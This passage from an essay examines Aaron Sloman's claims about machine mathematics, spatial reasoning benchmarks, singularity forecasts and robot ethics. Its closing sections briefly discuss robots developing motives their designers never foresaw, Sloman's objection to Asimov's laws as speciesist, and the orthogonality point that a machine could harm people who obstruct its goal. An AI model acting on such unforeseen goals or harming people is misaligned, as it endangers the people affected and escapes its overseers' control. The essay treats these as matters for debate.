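People are also worse at recognising necessity than Sloman's argument implies. He accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but says they often find and correct them. Young children have more trouble, and he cites Jean Piaget's evidence that most don't understand until they are five or six that if one set matches a second one-to-one, and the second matches a third, then the first must match the third. Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey (2007), in *Improbable or impossible?*, found that four-year-olds tend to say that merely unlikely events, such as finding an alligator under the bed, couldn't happen. Sloman points to children's reactions when a conjuror seems to separate two solid linked rings, but a child who thought the trick was just very unlikely might react the same way.

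He also says that toddlers and nest-building birds probably use such facts without recognising that they are necessary. If so, his argument is weaker for them than for Euclid, because we need to explain why they act sensibly in new situations, and a learning system might manage that without any concept of necessity.

*Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough* (2026) agrees with Sloman that mathematicians can't rely on deduction alone, since a blind search through possible deductions would take far too long. But it attributes mathematical innovation to matching patterns from the physical world, which seems very similar to the kind of learning Sloman thinks is inadequate. Sloman and the paper could both be partly right if pattern matching suggests ideas that mathematicians then prove must be true.

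### What machines have done since

Sloman's writings mix three claims: that learning systems can't do this kind of mathematics at all, that they don't do it as people do, and that they don't explain how people do it. He makes the first and boldest claim in the 2018 paper, where he says the learning systems he knows of "cannot even represent" impossibility. The abstract of *Gaps Between Human and Artificial Mathematics* makes the third claim, and the title of a 2019 talk on spatial reasoning, *Why current AI and neuroscience fail to replicate or explain ancient forms*, combines the first and third. When he complains about Hilbert's axioms, he is making the second claim, that machines don't do this mathematics as people do.

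In *A philosophically motivated view on AI and robotics* (2019), an interview that Beaudoin quotes at length in *What We Cut from Education*, Sloman grants that logic-based provers beat all humans at certain tasks, and he never said that computers are bad at mathematics in general. He made all these statements before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and he doesn't seem to have published anything about language models since.

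The claim that learning systems can't make mathematical and spatial discoveries has been refuted. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns what is impossible in space: a shape with room for a needle pointing in every direction can't have a smaller dimension than the space around it, even though its volume can be zero. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, followed a day later, and OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The models had a proof before anyone had a Lean version of it, which counts against the objection that the network only guesses and the necessity comes from Lean, a logical system. If Sloman's supporters reply that the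 models don't *understand* that the theorem must be true, they need to say what a system that understood it would do differently.

A counterexample is weaker evidence on this point, because it shows that something is possible, and a system could in principle find one by chance. By July 2026, someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that if a certain kind of polynomial map can be undone near every point, it can also be undone as a whole. One checks such a counterexample by computing a determinant and finding two inputs that the map sends to the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that checking this one is extremely quick but that brute force was very unlikely to have found it. Sloman had written that the successes of deep learning are "narrowly bounded by the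 data used", but this result counts against the idea that learned systems can only repeat what is in their data.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry works on problems closer to Euclid's. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trieu Trinh and colleagues (2024) combined a program that deduces consequences from fixed rules with a language model that suggests a new point or line when the deductions run out. They trained the language model on about 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs, and no human ones. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. A learned component therefore did the part of geometry that people usually think takes imagination, which is more evidence against the claim that such systems can't do it. However, the researchers supplied the rules, so AlphaGeometry doesn't show how anyone could have discovered them.

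Visual puzzles can help test whether machines reason as people do. In *Unfolding Spatial Cognition*, Linjie Li and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on about 4,000 problems, including whether a flat pattern of squares folds into a cube and whether a set of tangram pieces fits a shape. The models did well on simple two-dimensional movements but were close to guessing on the cubes and tangrams. People got nearly everything right, though the harder problems took them up to 29 seconds. Pictures of the intermediate steps made people about 7.5 seconds faster on average, but helped the models on some tasks and hurt them on others. We would expect this difference if people fold the cube in their heads and the models do something else.

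In *BabyVision* (January 2026), Liang Chen and colleagues tested people and AI models on 388 questions that need little language, such as following one line through a tangle. Adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, below the six-year-olds. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the scores may be a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. But they show that a model can be strong at formal reasoning and still do badly on puzzles that a child finds easy. Some of the errors, though, may come from how the models take in images rather than how they reason about space.

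None of this explains how people do it. Language models learn from text that includes Euclid and more than two thousand years of work by his successors, whereas Sloman wants to know how anyone discovered geometry when there was nobody to teach it. *Math Takes Two* (2026) proposes a benchmark closer to his question, though it concerns basic mathematics in general. It tests whether artificial agents can develop mathematical reasoning by communicating with each other, with no human language or mathematical notation to learn from. If they could, that would show one way mathematics can start without a teacher, but not whether it started that way among people.

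## Why does he doubt forecasts of a singularity?

Sloman thinks people who forecast a singularity underestimate how far machines have to go, because they haven't looked closely at what squirrels and toddlers can do. He argued this most directly in a 2012 reply to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA who had helped invent a widely used neural network for processing sequences. Their exchange appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays with replies from critics.

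### Schmidhuber's shrinking intervals

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber (2012) argues that the most notable events in human history have come at shorter and shorter intervals. He counts backwards in 80-year lifetimes from about 2040, which he calls Omega. His list begins with modern humans spreading out of Africa, 2⁹ (512) lifetimes, or 40,960 years, before Omega. Each later event is half as far from Omega as the one before, with agriculture about 10,000 years before Omega and writing about 5,000. The most recent dates in such a series are 1960, 2000 and 2020, and the next is 2030.

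If t is the year and Ω is 2040, events in this series occur at a rate of 1/((Ω − t) ln 2) per year, or roughly one every 55 years in 1960 and one every 7 years in 2030. The rate grows without limit as 2040 approaches, so the pattern has to break down by then, and Schmidhuber's Omega is in effect the singularity. He also pointed out that the computing power one euro could buy was growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, or doubling every 12 to 18 months, and that neural networks had begun to compete with humans in pattern recognition contests.

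Schmidhuber himself asked whether the speed-up is only a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past. If people remember one great event from the last 20 years, one from the 20 years before that, one from the 40 years before that, and so on, the events they remember will be closer together towards the present no matter when they live. A scholar in 1500 could therefore have concluded that history was about to converge.

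This is a serious problem for the argument, since nobody has an independent way to decide which events belong on the list. For 2020, for example, one could choose either the covid pandemic or GPT-3. Forecasts based on curves that reach infinity on a particular date also have a poor record. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

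### What Sloman asked for instead

Sloman's reply criticizes the benchmarks and ignores the historical pattern. He admits that he hasn't tried to follow all the mathematics, and he doesn't doubt that Schmidhuber's systems beat their rivals. But he can't see what the tests they win have to do with the intelligence of nest-building birds, elephants, apes or human toddlers. He also complains that the chapter keeps reporting how good the systems are without helping an outsider understand what the tasks are like or whether the methods would "scale out" to different ones.

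Sloman has no interest in programs that read handwriting, because he thinks there is no objective standard of correctness and the program only learns to agree with human labels. That seems hasty, since someone who writes a 7 on an envelope usually means a 7, and the letter goes to the wrong address if the machine reads it as a 1. His other objection, that such training doesn't explain *why* the human labels are correct, is stronger.

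His main objection is to how Schmidhuber defines the problem. At each time step t, a robot receives a list of numbers x(t) from its surroundings and produces a list of numbers y(t) as its action. Its goal is to maximise future success, which researchers usually write as the expected total of later rewards:

E[r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T)],

where T is the last step of its life. To Sloman this describes "data mining in a discrete stream of vectors". An animal has many senses and limbs working at the same time and at different speeds. Someone building a model also sees a structure that keeps getting more complicated, so that different relationships matter at different moments.

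But a camera image is a list of numbers too, and people can see cranes in photographs. A fixed format for inputs and outputs doesn't stop a system from building descriptions of any complexity in between, as Sloman's own account of virtual machines implies. His complaint is stronger as a point about what the formula leaves out. The formula states a goal that would suit almost any task, but doesn't specify what a machine would need to know to build anything.

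Sloman proposed a test in which a robot assembles Meccano parts into a toy crane after seeing a picture of one. The picture wouldn't show the back of the crane, so the robot would have to work out how the parts join there. It would have to fit some bolts before other parts blocked the way. It would also need some grasp of which structures are rigid. Three strips bolted into a triangle hold their shape, but four bolted into a square can collapse sideways, however strong the strips are. A child with a Meccano set soon discovers this, and Sloman calls this sort of discovery a toddler theorem.

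Sloman said he had shown such problems to several machine learning researchers and that none had come back with a demonstration. He suggested a meeting at which people inside and outside machine learning would agree on a set of challenges and later judge progress together. This is probably the best idea in the reply, because researchers who choose their own tests tend to choose ones that suit their methods.

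### How his tests have fared

Robots have come closest to the crane challenge by assembling furniture. In *Manual2Skill* (2025), Chenrui Tie and colleagues gave drawings from instruction manuals to a model that handles both pictures and text. The model identified which parts join and in what order, a second model estimated the position of each part, and a planning program turned this information into movements. The robot assembled several real pieces of IKEA furniture. But a manual already divides the job into steps, which someone copying a crane from one picture has to discover.

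Other recent work is impressive but further from what Sloman wanted. Carmakers have tried out humanoid robots in their plants for jobs such as moving and loading parts, which is much easier than assembling parts into a machine that has to move. Researchers have also controlled robots with general-purpose language models, which were not built for any particular robot or job. Their successes therefore partly answer Sloman's question about whether such methods carry over to new kinds of task.

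Nobody appears to have shown a robot building a Meccano crane from a picture. One reason may be that few people have tried, since the challenge never became a standard benchmark. An engineer could program an industrial arm with every movement needed for one particular crane, but the challenge is for the robot to work out those movements from the picture.

Machines have done much better on Sloman's other request, which was to match feats that people would admire in an outstanding school pupil or university student. He said that matching Newton, Einstein and Mozart could come later. In mathematics, AI systems are well past student level, as the proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows. He also asked for a detailed analysis of how a machine achieves such things, and nobody can yet give a complete one for a large language model.

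In a 2015 note, Sloman set a harder standard, observing that no AI system could start with a baby's mind, develop as a toddler does, and grow up to be a mathematician, a plumber or a ballet dancer. That still seems true. It matters a great deal for understanding minds, but less for predicting what machines will be able to do by 2040.

### Could machines get there without the squirrel?

Sloman does not argue in his reply to Schmidhuber that machine intelligence is impossible. He repeated in 2017 that he wasn't claiming AI would never match natural intelligence, only that most researchers overlook how hard it will be.

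Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, who also replied to Schmidhuber, were much harsher. They called people who expect the singularity "irrational fideists", meaning that they believe on faith. They argued that faster computers don't supply the right programs, and that Schmidhuber had picked his breakthroughs to suit his own kind of AI. Both points are fair. But they also argued that automatic programming was "wholly and embarrassingly stalled" and that toddlers were far more eloquent than any machine, at a time when the best conversational program they could name was Apple's Siri. They said they would take notice when a machine could debate them sensibly in real time. Language models can now do that, and can write long programs from ordinary descriptions, so Sloman's crane has lasted better as a test.

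Even so, a forecaster could accept everything Sloman says about squirrels and still expect a singularity. The classic argument for one, which the statistician I. J. Good published in the 1960s, is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed us at it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This requires a machine that is good at AI research, even if it is very bad at building with Meccano. Sloman could answer that such research depends on the abilities toddlers have, but the recent results in mathematics make this harder to believe.

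Thorstad disputes the part of the forecast that Sloman does not address. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that we have good reason to expect them to improve fast enough afterwards for a singularity. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Growth that fast would have to continue while good ideas became harder to find, as they usually do. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one between the 1950s and the 2000s.

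Whether harder ideas stop an explosion depends on how much harder they get. Suppose that AI research goes twice as fast each time AI doubles in ability, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third 6.75, and any number of doublings would fit into 48 months. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third 18.75, so progress slows down.

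Thorstad's example of computer chips is awkward for his argument. He notes that the number of components on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, although research became eighteen times less productive. That is about 21 doublings, so each needed only about 1.14 times as much research as the one before. On those figures, ideas became harder to find slowly enough to allow an intelligence explosion. The comparison is loose, though, because doubling the components on a chip doesn't make a system twice as good at research, and making the chips also requires building factories.

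Sloman has made forecasts too. In 1978, he didn't expect the remaining problems of building a mind to be solved within a hundred years. By 2015 he was saying that only people who fail to understand the gaps could believe machines would overtake us in the next few decades, and that we might understand enough in "the next few centuries". But he can't predict how long the gaps will take to close from their size alone. He would also need an estimate of the speed of progress, which he doesn't give.

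### Who should be afraid of whom?

Sloman has worried more about people mistreating intelligent machines than about the machines harming people. In the epilogue to his 1978 book, he accepted that people would one day build artefacts that think and feel. He doubted that people should build them, because he thought people could not be trusted to look after "a new form of life".

Sloman argued that a really helpful robot would need desires and emotions, since it would sometimes have to feel that something was urgent. It would also have to revise its motives as circumstances changed, and it might come to want things its designers had never foreseen. He expected people to enslave such robots or limit their minds in advance, as the state does with the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Many readers who abhor that treatment of human babies wouldn't object to it for robots, and Sloman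 asked whether it was too extreme to call this racialism. He hoped for machines wise enough to cure us of such attitudes. Failing that, he suggested, they might generously keep us in reserves, armed with clubs, stones and "perhaps the occasional neutron-bomb".

He has the same objection to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. In Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. The University of Memphis' *The 3 Laws of Robotics* prints an email in which Sloman calls the laws "pretty silly" and a form of racialism or speciesism. He sees no reason why a robot that is as intelligent as you, has lived as long and has as many friends and dependants should be subject to different ethical rules. He also thinks the laws are too vague to program. A parent may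 be right to forcibly restrain a child, while a stranger who did the same might be harming the child. The laws also don't cover what to do when protecting one person hurts another.

In the same email, Sloman says that intelligent machines are very unlikely to treat humans worse than humans already treat one another. He expects more intelligent machines to be less prone to cruelty from greed, nationalism or religious intolerance, because they will have "far better goals to pursue".

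The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagrees, arguing that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. The two men moved in some of the same circles. *Artificial Intelligence* (Ford, 2013) presents an interview with Sloman at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford, which Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute put on. Sloman's theory seems to support Bostrom's claim. If motives come from an architecture, as Sloman says a child's wish to stack cups does, a clever machine with a different architecture could have very different motives, and nothing guarantees that they would be better. A machine could also do terrible harm without greed or hatred, just because people were in the way of its goal.

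In the University of Memphis email, Sloman says that designers of robots that aren't like humans have the same responsibilities as people who design nuclear power plants, chemical works or giant dams. He adds that most threats from robots will be tiny by comparison "in the foreseeable future", partly because progress in AI is so hard. That reassurance depends on his estimate of the pace of progress, and AI has since advanced much faster than he expected.
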